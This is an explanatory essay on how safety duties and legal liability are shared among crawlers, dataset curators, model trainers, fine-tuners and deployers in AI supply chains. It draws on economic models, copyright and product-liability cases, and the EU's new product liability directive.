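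Each agency adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. The total at that point is the agency's target. The provider's work counts towards the target, so the agency adds only what is missing. If the provider's training rises by the equivalent of ten of the agency's own examples, the agency makes ten fewer. Total safety doesn't fall, although this looks like free-riding. If the provider alone exceeds the target, the agency adds nothing and total safety rises.

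### Why the provider does too little

To illustrate how the fee affects the provider with invented numbers, suppose 100 agencies each have a target of 100. An example costs 1, whoever makes it, and *n* examples from the provider are worth √*n* of an agency's own. The fee gives the provider half of what its model saves each agency.

| | Provider's examples | Worth to each agency | Each agency adds | Total cost of training |
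|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider does nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Provider's own choice | 625 | 25 | 75 | 8,125 |
| Cheapest for the industry | 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 7,500 |

The provider stops at 625 examples because its fees don't rise enough to cover the cost of adding more. Going to 2,500 would cost it 1,875 and save the agencies 2,500, but its fees would rise by only half of that saving, 1,250.

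The agencies would together be willing to pay for the extra examples, but each one bargains separately, after the provider has trained the model. By then an agency gets the same model whether or not it rewards the provider for past effort. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests that a subsidy to the provider, funded partly by taxes on the industry, might help.

Total safety is 100 in every row. As long as the agencies top up what they receive, the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive without reducing it. Safety falls only when the provider's training determines the total, which can happen when there are many agencies and training by the provider is cheap. Tsoy finds that a provider does more when customers pay a subscription than when they pay per use, because a per-use charge raises the cost of every sale and shrinks the market.

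Competition among the agencies has mixed effects on safety spending. Lower accident costs help an agency take customers from its rivals, so agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. But stronger competition also reduces each agency's sales and profits, which can lead it to spend less on safety.

### What a floor does in Tsoy's game

With the invented numbers, a floor of 90 on the agencies changes nothing, because they already reach 100 and would even if the provider withdrew. With a floor of 120, the provider still makes 625 examples and each agency adds 95 instead of 75. Tsoy proves that a floor on the downstream firms never reduces the provider's investment.

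If the provider faced a floor of 2,500 examples, the agencies would cut their own work to 50 each. Total safety would stay at 100 and the industry would save 625. An upstream floor therefore raises safety only if it requires more safety from the provider than the agencies would have reached on their own.

High floors may lead the agencies to stop using the AI model or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement throughout, with large enough fines and reliable audits. Laufer and colleagues' backfiring result depends on a similar assumption. In their model, a generalist withdraws because it is sure that the specialist will comply or walk away.

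Tsoy also asks what happens if the law makes the provider pay for part of each accident. If the law only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, neither safety nor anyone's profit changes, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. In the medical letter example, by contrast, the division of the loss decided who screened, because the parties never bargained. Tsoy's result requires the provider and each agency to negotiate over the agency's safety work as well as the fee. It also requires a fee that the provider can raise, and the publisher of a free model doesn't charge one.

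Adding to the agencies' existing liability makes each accident more expensive for them, which encourages training, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages training. The first effect is larger if training can prevent most of the accidents that the new liability covers.

### Why the two results differ

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier game's simplified costs and its lack of downstream competition and detailed bargaining. The costs seem to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the specialist adds the same 0.25 whether the model is safe or unsafe. A weak floor changes what the specialist would do if the generalist withdrew, and the generalist takes advantage of that. Tsoy's firms aim for a target and make up any shortfall on their own, so a floor below the target gives the provider no new way to shift work onto them, even with a single firm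 and a fixed fee.

Bargaining also matters when the provider already does more than the downstream firms would do alone. A floor between those two levels would let the provider cut back and leave the firms to comply. In Tsoy's game, the firms would then gain less from the AI model and pay a lower fee, so the provider would bear part of the cost it tried to pass on. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the generalist agrees its share before investing, so it can pass on the cost as long as the specialist does not walk away.

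Neither payment scheme describes the whole market. Bargaining over fees afterwards fits large customers that can threaten to switch suppliers. A small deployer that pays a published price can penalize the provider for a less safe model only by leaving. A trainer that publishes its weights for free has no fee to lose, but it also has little revenue to protect by investing. In Laufer and colleagues' formula, a generalist with a tiny share of the revenue invests almost nothing, so a weak floor can't reduce its effort much. Tsoy finds that firms that build on a free model generally end up with lower total safety than firms that pay a provider, because no provider is adding safety on their behalf.

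The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether a deployer that receives a less safe model does more to compensate. It probably will if it can foresee losing customers or being fined after an accident. If most of the harm falls on strangers, the deployer has little reason to compensate, and the provider knows this.

### What both games leave out

Both games begin with the firm that trains the general-purpose model, so neither includes crawlers or curators. Adding a stage for them would not be enough, because Common Crawl and LAION give their data away and so have no revenue share to protect and no fee that a dissatisfied trainer could bargain down. Under either game's assumptions, they would spend nothing on safety for others' sake, but in practice they do some screening, for reasons the formulas don't include.

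The games also treat safety as an amount that a later party can increase. That is reasonable for rude answers, which a deployer can block, but much less so for dangerous knowledge, which a trainer can easily filter out only before training. A specialist that receives a model full of such knowledge can't simply add the missing safety, however high its floor is. Tsoy allows for several safety properties in an extension, but the downstream firm can still improve each one with more data.

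The main versions also leave out harm to outsiders. In Laufer and colleagues' game, safety matters only because customers pay for it, so the 0.5 that the two firms can earn together is the best result for them but doesn't account for harm to the patient in the medical letter example. Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts profits and what consumers get from the products, but not the harm accidents do to them.

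Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix and finds that it doesn't always justify more safety spending. Safer models lower costs, so firms sell more, and more sales can mean more accidents that training can't prevent. The appendix still links harm to the amount sold to consumers and doesn't account separately for people who never use the product. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lesser errors that become rarer with more training data.

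*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) does include harm to society. In its model, many deployers each decide how much to check. One deployer's checks also help the others by producing tools, precedents and shared knowledge about safety. Each deployer pays the full cost of its own checks but bears only a fraction of the harm when something goes wrong. As that fraction shrinks, deployers check less, and in the extreme case nobody checks anything. The mechanism resembles the one in the medical letter example, except that the deployers share knowledge of how to check, while the three firms shared a single harmful document.

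### Newer models and the missing evidence

*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) applies the generalist and specialist set-up to rules on how open a model must be. A developer that makes its model more open earns less direct revenue, since it can no longer charge for use, but may improve its reputation. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) studies one provider and two competing firms that pay to fine-tune and run its model. Policies that encourage the firms to compete on quality always benefit consumers and raise the provider's profit at the firms' expense. Encouraging price competition or subsidising computing power helps consumers only under some cost conditions. These results concern consumers and profits, so they don't show what a safety floor would do.

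These models have not been tested against data from real firms. Laufer and colleagues consider it impractical to test every possible rule empirically, and Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East that their model "is not a measure of any existing law". Tsoy's results are also purely mathematical. The closest evidence is the laboratory experiment by Jacob and colleagues, in which first movers were more careful than expected. That is some reason to doubt that a generalist would withdraw completely.

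Some evidence also bears on the assumption that the downstream party only ever adds safety. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of how models handle dangerous requests in six scientific fields, included six models that developers had specialised in scientific subjects. These were no safer than general models, and extra safety training was often too little to repair the damage that further training can do to a model's safeguards. Six models are a small sample, and the test didn't examine whether their developers faced any consequences from accidents. But the result fits badly with the idea that specialist developers reliably add whatever safety is missing.

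Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that further training could lower safety, especially for models with public weights, but leave the problem for later work. If it does, a safety floor on the generalist no longer guarantees any level of safety in the finished product, so a regulator would also need to test the model after the last party has trained it.

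## Why a party may prefer not to know

A party that would have to pay for all of a harm may still avoid checking for it if it becomes liable only once it knows. Many rules work this way, and they seem fair because it is hard to blame people for a file they never saw. But these rules discourage parties from finding out about harms, and each party can largely decide how much it knows.

### A curator that looks and one that doesn't

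Suppose a curator's dataset has an even chance of containing leaked medical records, which would do harm of 100 if they stayed in. A scan costs 2 and would find them all. Dealing with them would cost another 30, because the curator would have to rebuild and retest the dataset and warn everyone who had downloaded it.

| | Looks | Doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the scan | 2 | 0 |
| Expected cost of dealing with what it finds | 15 | 0 |
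| Expected harm to patients | 0 | 50 |
| Curator pays, if liable only for what it knew | 17 | 0 |
| Curator pays, if also liable for what it should have found | 17 | 50 |

Scanning the records and dealing with the results costs 17 and prevents harm of 50, so the curator should do it. But if the curator owes compensation only for records it knew about, it saves 17 by not looking. Making the scan free would hardly help, because dealing with the results accounts for 15 of the 17. That cost can be large in practice. LAION's dataset, for example, was offline for eight months after Thiel's audit.

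Checking for problems also creates evidence that an opponent in a lawsuit may ask for, since a scan report records what the curator knew and when. This is why legal privilege over bias tests has become an issue in the hiring-software case Mobley v. Workday. Publicity can also penalise the party that checks. A company that never scans has nothing to report, but when Amazon scanned its training data in 2025, the headline was about how much abuse material it had found.

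Some companies look for problems anyway, as Amazon did, out of conscience or because they fear a worse scandal later. The table shows only what the liability rule adds to or subtracts from those motives.

### Copyright after Cox v. Sony

Until 2026, US copyright law gave companies a reason not to look for unlawful copying by their users. *Contributory infringement* means being liable for someone else's unlawful copying. Under a test that appeals courts had used since 1971, a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Courts often required an online service to know of specific infringing files, so a service that knew only that some users were copying songs was less likely to be liable than one that had a list of the songs.

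A company that avoided looking could still be held liable, because some courts also considered what it should have known. *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that a New York judge let a contributory infringement claim against OpenAI go ahead on that basis as late as December 2025.

The Supreme Court changed the test for contributory copyright liability on 25 March 2026 in Cox v. Sony. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet access provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music illegally. Over two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that all nine justices sided with Cox,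 and seven of them joined an opinion that limits contributory liability to providers that intend their service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service with no other commercially significant use.

Knowledge alone is no longer enough to make a provider liable for its customers' infringement. Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* reports that Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to the Court's reasoning, which she said let providers sell connections to infringers "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement".

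A company now risks much less if it checks for infringement by its customers and finds some, so it has less reason to stay ignorant. But it also has less reason to act on what it finds. If a rule like this covered the medical records in the example, the curator could scan at a cost of 2, find the records and leave them in place, and patients would still face an expected harm of 50.

The ruling affected the AI cases within months. The New York Times dropped its claim that OpenAI was liable for infringement by ChatGPT's users. It tried instead to argue that Microsoft had built a computing platform specifically to train OpenAI's models and had chosen data for it that heavily featured the newspaper's work, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). That claim would have tested when a company that supplies a single model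 trainer is offering a service tailored to infringement, a question that seems to remain open. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that in August the judge refused to let the newspaper add the claim because it had not shown good cause.

Cox helps parties that supply others more than parties that do the copying. A crawler that stores a page, or a trainer that downloads a picture, makes a copy itself. Unless a defence such as fair use applies, it can be liable for direct infringement even if it did not know the work was under copyright. Knowledge can still matter, because US courts may award higher damages for wilful infringement.

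### Hosts that wait for a notice

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 separately protects websites that host other people's files. A host isn't liable for users' infringing uploads if it doesn't know about them and removes them promptly once it does. It must also have a policy for removing repeat infringers, and it loses the protection if it profits directly from infringement it could control. The Act expressly does not require hosts to monitor their sites. Ochoa describes how courts have therefore read the knowledge condition narrowly, because a host would have to search for the particular files if general awareness of infringement counted.

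This leaves copyright owners to do the searching, which works tolerably well for a record company looking for its own songs. It works much less well for the people whose résumés Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool. Few of them probably knew the dataset existed, and finding one résumé among billions of links takes tools that most people don't have. Without a notice, the host of such a dataset has little reason to search it.

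A party can also design its product so that it knows little about how people use it. Napster, the music-sharing service, kept a central index of its users' files, and in 2001 an appeals court held that it was probably liable because it could have searched the index and blocked infringing songs. Two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, then distributed software that needed no central index, and they had no control over how people used it after release. The Supreme Court still ruled against them in 2005 because they had promoted their software to people who wanted free music. The Court also counted as evidence that neither had tried to develop a filter, but said that a missing filter would not have been enough by itself.

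A trainer that publishes its weights is in a similar position to Grokster after release, though it may have good reasons to publish, such as letting outsiders study the model. If it sells access instead, it can see misuse and must decide how to respond.

### When the law forbids looking

Checking for images of child sexual abuse can itself be a crime, since opening a suspect picture means possessing it, so Thiel's team never opened the pictures in its audit. US law requires online services to report the abuse images they know about but does not require them to search. A company that scans may therefore take on a duty to report that it would not otherwise have had.

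To test whether an image generator will produce abuse material, a tester has to ask for it, and if the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image. The technology news site DIGIT reported that this criminal liability kept UK developers from running such tests. Without tests, they would learn of a weakness only after an offender had used it.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a defence for testers. Ministers can authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test, according to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The government's factsheet on the Act calls this a delegated power, so the defence depends on regulations that say who may test and for what purpose. The Act became law on 29 April, but only parts of it came into force in June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act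 2026* (2026). Testers have no more protection than before until regulations cover them. Someone like the outsider who first reported problem images in LAION-5B would probably never be authorised.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator that someone has made or adapted to produce abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The official text still marks this part as not in force. It treats ignorance in two ways:

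- A website that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out.
- Anyone else charged with possessing or supplying such a generator has to prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it.

A model-sharing site can therefore wait for a report, but a fine-tuner takes a risk if it ignores an obviously suspicious name on a model it passes on. According to the factsheet, the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse images and does not cover ordinary AI developers.

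### Research exceptions and "data laundering"

A supply chain can also separate the party that may lawfully collect data from the party that profits from it. European copyright law lets research organisations copy works for automated analysis even if the owners object. Companies may also copy works for this purpose unless the owners have reserved their rights, which for works online requires a machine-readable notice.

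In 2022 the American writer Andy Baio called the resulting arrangement "data laundering". His main example was Stable Diffusion. LAION, a non-profit, compiled the links, a university group in Munich developed the model, and Stability AI, which had supported the work with computing power, built a business on it. Baio complained that companies benefit from data that academics and non-profits collected, while those groups shield the companies from accountability for how it was collected.

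German courts have since examined LAION's part. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock-photo site to compare it with its caption. The site's terms prohibited automated copying. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim under the research exception. It held that compiling a dataset could count as research, that LAION had published the dataset free of charge, and that companies' later use of it did not affect the exception. The Hamburg appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025. It held that LAION could rely on the general exception as well, because the site's terms had not been machine-readable when LAION made the copy in 2021. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

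The best reply to Baio's charge of laundering is that LAION's exception covers only LAION, so a company that trains on the pictures needs its own legal basis for each copy it downloads.

Copyright owners' reservations of rights often get lost between the dataset maker and the trainer. LAION could ignore them if it was acting as a researcher. A trainer in Europe must respect them, but it starts from a list of image links and may never visit the pages where the images appear or read their terms. CommonPool's download tool ignores robots.txt, so a trainer using it can easily miss reservations made there.

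To stop companies from hiding behind researchers, German law denies the exception to a research organisation if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. The Regional Court found that Kneschke had not shown this. Free publication makes a dataset useful to industry, but it also helps protect the organisation that collected it, because a company that downloads what everyone else can download gets no preferential access.

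### What one party knows and the next cannot find out

Parties also stay ignorant without choosing to. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a party can't see. A party generally knows who its direct partners are and perhaps who their partners are, but little beyond that. One of the paper's examples is exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition for universities. A university knows the software company and may know about Amazon, but it is unlikely to know who labelled the faces the system learned from. If the system worked badly for some students, the university might notice only when those students complained.

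A party's ignorance undermines laws that tell it to assess and reduce its risks. A good assessment requires both the provider's knowledge of how the model was built and the customer's knowledge of how it is used. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases nobody knows enough about both. They suggest that providers ask customers about their purposes, as banks do, and that firms track data as it moves between them. They concede that monitoring customers would reveal only a step or two of the chain.

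The law sometimes benefits companies that know less about their supply chains. Under EU data protection law, people have a right to know who received their personal data, but a company that doesn't know the recipients may name only the categories they belong to, which Cobbe and colleagues call "significantly less useful". A company that keeps poor records therefore has less to disclose.

Information can deteriorate even when every party is honest and willing to share it. Hopkins and colleagues studied this with an invented hiring tool that scores applicants using other firms' models, such as one that extracts text from a CV. When a rejected applicant asks why, the hiring firm combines its suppliers' explanations with its own because it can't inspect their models. Each explanation estimates, with some error, how much a small change in each input would change a model's answer.

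Hopkins and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average squared error in the combined explanation. For a chain of *d* models in a row, it is

*C*₃^(*d*−1) × *E* + *C*₄ × (1 + *C*₃ + … + *C*₃^(*d*−2)),

where *E* is the error of the explanation at the top of the chain, and *C*₃ and *C*₄ depend on the models and on how noisy each estimate is. If *C*₃ were 2, a chain of four models could carry 8*E* + 7*C*₄, and each extra model would roughly double that. The hiring firm could avoid the problem by querying its suppliers' models directly, but one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, and it pays for each of them.

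A simulation with small neural networks and artificial data then compared the combined explanation with one from somebody who could examine the whole system. The two agreed less as the chain got longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. Applicants following the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision. The simulation involved no real applicants or firms. The mathematics covers numerical explanations, so it supports only by analogy the idea that a curator's notes on screening get worse as firms pass them along.

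Hopkins and colleagues also describe hidden interactions, which are more directly relevant to screening. A fine-tuner may combine a model with a dataset from another supplier without knowing that the model was trained on some of the same data. If both suppliers relied on the same curator's filter, the fine-tuner would count one check as two.

Other gaps are deliberate. A trainer that published a full list of its sources would help its customers, but also anyone preparing to sue it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores large AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index had added new criteria and companies,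 so the fall doesn't show that the same firms became that much more secretive. Still, a deployer that asks what its supplier screened for will often get no answer, though the AI Act's mandatory summary of training data may help.

### Rules that penalise not looking

The long-standing legal doctrine of *wilful blindness* treats a party that deliberately avoided learning a fact as if it had known it. The leading US civil case, Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), concerned a company that copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that a party must believe the fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so knowing that there is a substantial risk isn't enough.

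The doctrine applies more easily to a party that stops looking after finding signs of a problem than to one that never looks. A curator that found medical letters in a small sample and then cancelled the full scan might meet both conditions. A curator that never took a sample probably wouldn't, and neither would the curator in the table, which believes there is only an even chance of a problem.

Negligence rules go further, because a party can be liable for failing to find what a careful party would have found. In the bottom row of the table, where these rules apply, not looking costs the curator 50 and looking costs 17. As with the medical letter, the rule fails if too few victims claim successfully, because not looking then becomes cheaper. Here that happens if less than 34 percent of the expected harm leads to successful claims. US trademark law has a similar standard, under which a supplier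 is liable if it has "reason to know" that a customer is infringing. Ochoa expects defendants to use Cox to attack that standard.

*Vicarious liability* does not require knowledge. In US copyright law, it falls on a party that has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. The Supreme Court did not change this rule in *Cox*, and copyright owners will probably rely on it more. But the profit condition can be hard to meet. The appeals court had already cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed, and a chatbot company with a flat subscription could make the same argument. The supervision condition may also encourage a company to give up control that it could have used for screening.

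Under EU data protection law, a company that influences how others process personal data can't escape responsibility just by arranging not to see the data. Cobbe and colleagues note that the EU's top court has treated organisations as responsible in such cases even when they never had access to the data.

The most direct remedy is a duty to search. In November 2026 the British regulator Ofcom finalised rules that would require large platforms to use tools to detect child sexual abuse material, including images no one has reported before. According to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026), the rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves, and this duty covers only content users share publicly. Under such a rule, a platform gains nothing by staying ignorant, because the regulator can check whether it ran the tools without proving what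 it knew. But the duty applies to platforms that carry users' posts, so it probably would not cover a curator that compiles a dataset from the web and publishes it on its own site.

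## Who must compensate an injured person

Even careful screening misses some problems, and anyone injured as a result has to find someone who will pay. Courts dealt with this long before AI, because products such as ladders and drugs also pass through several firms before reaching the user. American courts are now applying the rules developed for those products to AI, and the EU has rewritten its own rules to cover software.

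Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a customer to take ten times the right dose of a heart drug, and the customer ends up in hospital. The chain rents the model from a trainer. The trainer used a curator's dataset that included a web page with a misplaced decimal point, and the curator had taken the page from a crawler's archive.

### Every seller

In most American states, anyone in the business of selling a product may have to compensate a person injured by a defect in it, even if the defect arose earlier in the chain. Someone who falls off a faulty ladder can sue the shop, the wholesaler and the factory without first finding out which of them made the mistake. The rule also gives shops a reason to choose their suppliers carefully. Many states now exempt a shop that did nothing wrong, often only if the injured person can sue the manufacturer and the manufacturer can pay.

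The customer would use this rule against the pharmacy chain. It suits a deployer, which runs a business and chose the model, but not a non-profit crawler that gives its archive away, because the crawler isn't in the business of selling anything.

The chain might reply that its chatbot supplied information, which isn't a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products after air crashes, and compared a chart to a compass.

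A training dataset arguably has more in common with an aeronautical chart than with a book. The court in *Winter* worried that liability would discourage people from publishing ideas, but developers use the billions of web pages in a dataset to train a model, rather than reading them for their ideas.

### The maker of a part

A firm that makes a part is responsible for defects in that part. Under the *component-parts doctrine*, it normally isn't responsible when another firm puts a sound part to a bad use. It loses this protection if it played a substantial role in integrating the part into the finished product and that integration made the product defective.

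DuPont benefited from this rule in the 1990s. Vitek, a small company, had used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants that broke down and damaged patients' bones. DuPont had told Vitek that it did not make Teflon for medical use and that Vitek would have to rely on its own judgement. When Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont generally won, but the cases were expensive to defend, and DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for implants. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect such suppliers.

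The trainer in the pharmacy case would compare its model to Teflon, since both have thousands of uses and the maker can't study them all. The comparison works if the model performed as documented and the pharmacy chain used it for dosing advice against the trainer's instructions. It works less well if the model had learned the wrong dose, because the fault would lie in the model itself. Every model makes some mistakes, so the customer would still have to show that this one fell short of a reasonable standard. Many trainers also keep running and updating their models and help large customers adapt them, which could count as a substantial role. A curator could call its dataset a raw material, but the dataset itself contained the misplaced decimal point.

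### Buyers who know the danger

A supplier doesn't have to warn a buyer who already knows about a danger, or who should know because of their training. California's highest court accepted this *sophisticated-user* defence in 2008 against an air-conditioning technician who had worked with refrigerant that gives off toxic gas when heated. A related defence covers suppliers that rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn others. In a 2016 asbestos case, the same court required the supplier to show that it had actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to do so.

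Common Crawl could argue that any large trainer knows the web is full of errors and abuse. This is a good argument for large trainers and familiar dangers, but a weaker one if the downloader is a student. Reliance is also hard to prove when anyone can download the files anonymously. A curator would struggle to use the defence for something only it knew, such as a flaw in its filter. The defence covers only missing warnings, so it doesn't excuse a defect.

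Drug companies can use a similar defence, called the *learned-intermediary* defence. A company that adequately warns a doctor about a prescription drug usually doesn't have to warn the patient too. Trainers would like deployers to be treated like the doctor. But a doctor examines the patient and decides whether the drug is suitable, whereas the pharmacy's chatbot sent its answer straight to the customer.

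The learned intermediary defence fits better if a hospital doctor reads the AI's suggestion before it reaches the patient. Even then, the defence requires that the doctor was properly warned, and many models come without even a model card. In 1999, New Jersey's highest court refused to let a drug company use the defence when it had advertised directly to patients. A company that trains a chatbot and markets it to the public could face the same objection.

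### Claims between the firms

A firm that has paid the injured person may try to recover money from the others. *Contribution* divides the loss between the firms responsible. If a court awards $100,000 and finds the pharmacy chain 60 percent responsible, a chain that has paid the full amount can claim $40,000 from the trainer. *Indemnity* shifts the whole loss to another firm, and a court may grant it even without a contract. The usual example is a shop that sold a defective product in a sealed box and recovers the full amount from the factory.

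A deployer rarely resembles that shop. The pharmacy chain wrote the chatbot's instructions, connected it to a list of drugs and decided not to block questions about doses. It might well obtain contribution, but full indemnity would be hard to justify. When AI suppliers write indemnities into their terms, they usually require the customer to indemnify the supplier.

### What counts as a product in the EU

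*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. A chatbot already on sale by then stays under the old rules until someone modifies it so much that it counts as a new product.

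The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) now expressly treats software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, cover software on a device, in the cloud or sold as a service, and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. They exclude information, including the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software".

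The EU's top court drew a similar line in a 2021 case under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader developed a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The pharmacy chain would cite that case. The customer would answer that the chatbot is software and that running it produced the wrong dose. The new directive's recitals support the customer by describing software as able to cause damage "through its execution", but no court has yet applied them to a chatbot's answer.

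A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. According to the European Union's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a reminder under the chat box that the chatbot can make mistakes wouldn't be enough by itself. Manufacturers also have to expect some misuse, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

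### How the directive treats each party

The table applies the directive's text to the parties in the chain when a product injures someone. Courts have still to test these readings.

| Party | Probable position | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit crawler | Not liable | It distributes information, and not commercially |
| Curator giving away a dataset | Not liable | The same |
| Curator selling a dataset | Uncertain; perhaps a component maker | A dataset is information |
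| Trainer selling access | Liable as a manufacturer | The fault lay in the deployer's design |
| Non-profit trainer publishing an open model | Not liable | The open-source exclusion |
| Fine-tuner selling an altered model | Liable if the change was substantial | The fault lay in a part it didn't change |
| Deployer | Liable as a manufacturer, also for faulty parts | The product was not defective |

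A firm that sells another company's chatbot under its own brand also counts as the manufacturer. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor becomes liable if the injured person can't identify anyone responsible in the EU and the distributor fails to name such a firm, or its own supplier, within a month. A distributor that keeps no record of its suppliers therefore risks liability, whereas the privacy rule lets a company with poor records disclose less.

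Dataset curators might be liable even though the directive excludes information. The directive holds component makers liable and defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible", that a manufacturer builds into a product or connects to it. The European Union also implies in the recitals that some components are not themselves products. A person injured by an AI product could therefore argue that a dataset is a component even though it isn't a product.

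It is hard to treat a training dataset as a component because the trainer uses it to adjust a model and doesn't ship it with the finished software. A supplier that feeds data continuously into a product is more exposed to liability. The recitals give live traffic data in a navigation system as an example of a *related service*, which counts as a component. A company that supplies drug information to the pharmacy's chatbot every day might fall under the same rule.

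The open-source exclusion covers free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". Uploading software to a public site doesn't count as commercial by itself, and non-profits normally fall within the exclusion. Ai2's Olmo models probably qualify. Meta's Llama is a harder case because a company can act commercially even when it charges nothing. The recitals also describe open-source licences as ones that let anyone use the software freely, but Llama's licence restricts how people may use it.

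A deployer that builds an excluded model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects, and the injured person has no claim under the directive against the model's publisher. The pharmacy chain would therefore have a stronger reason to test a free model than one it rents, because it couldn't share the cost of compensation with the free model's publisher.

### Control after release and changes by others

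A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software, a related service or a missing safety update within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A trainer that runs its model on its own servers can update it at any time, so it can't easily blame later events. A trainer that publishes its weights can't update the copies people have downloaded. Giving up control can therefore reduce a company's liability, as with Grokster's file-sharing software.

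Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially takes on the duties of a manufacturer. If product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or changes a hazard or increases the risk. Fine-tuning a general chatbot to recommend drug doses might meet both conditions, while training it to write in a company's house style probably wouldn't.

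The fine-tuner can defend itself by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. A mechanic who replaced a car's brakes can easily prove this if the defect was in the steering wheel. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the fine-tuner might have to run the same test on the original and altered versions to show that both gave the wrong dose.

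It is also unclear when a modification is within the original manufacturer's control. Control includes changes that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", which seems to cover fine-tuning that a trainer sells as a service. A licence that lets strangers alter downloaded weights is harder to classify. If it counts as consent, the trainer could stay liable for changes it never saw.

### Proving what went wrong

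The customer has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

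If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely for a court to presume it. The European Union adds in the recitals that the customer doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time. What the company itself knew doesn't matter, so not looking for defects doesn't help a trainer. For LAION's illegal links, the defence would depend on whether anyone could have found them in 2022, and Thiel thought that any child-safety organisation could have helped. According to the law firm Reed Smith's alert *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude this defence and Germany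 will keep it, except for genetic engineering.

A stranger's wrongdoing doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability either, as long as the product was defective. If opponents of AI had planted the wrong dose online to sabotage crawlers, the pharmacy chain and the trainer would still owe the customer full compensation. The customer can receive less if they were careless, for example by ignoring an update that would have fixed the fault.

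### One claim against several firms

If the chain and the trainer are both liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the customer can demand the full amount from either. The firm that pays may then seek recourse from the other under national law. No contract can limit what either owes the customer, and national law can't cap it.

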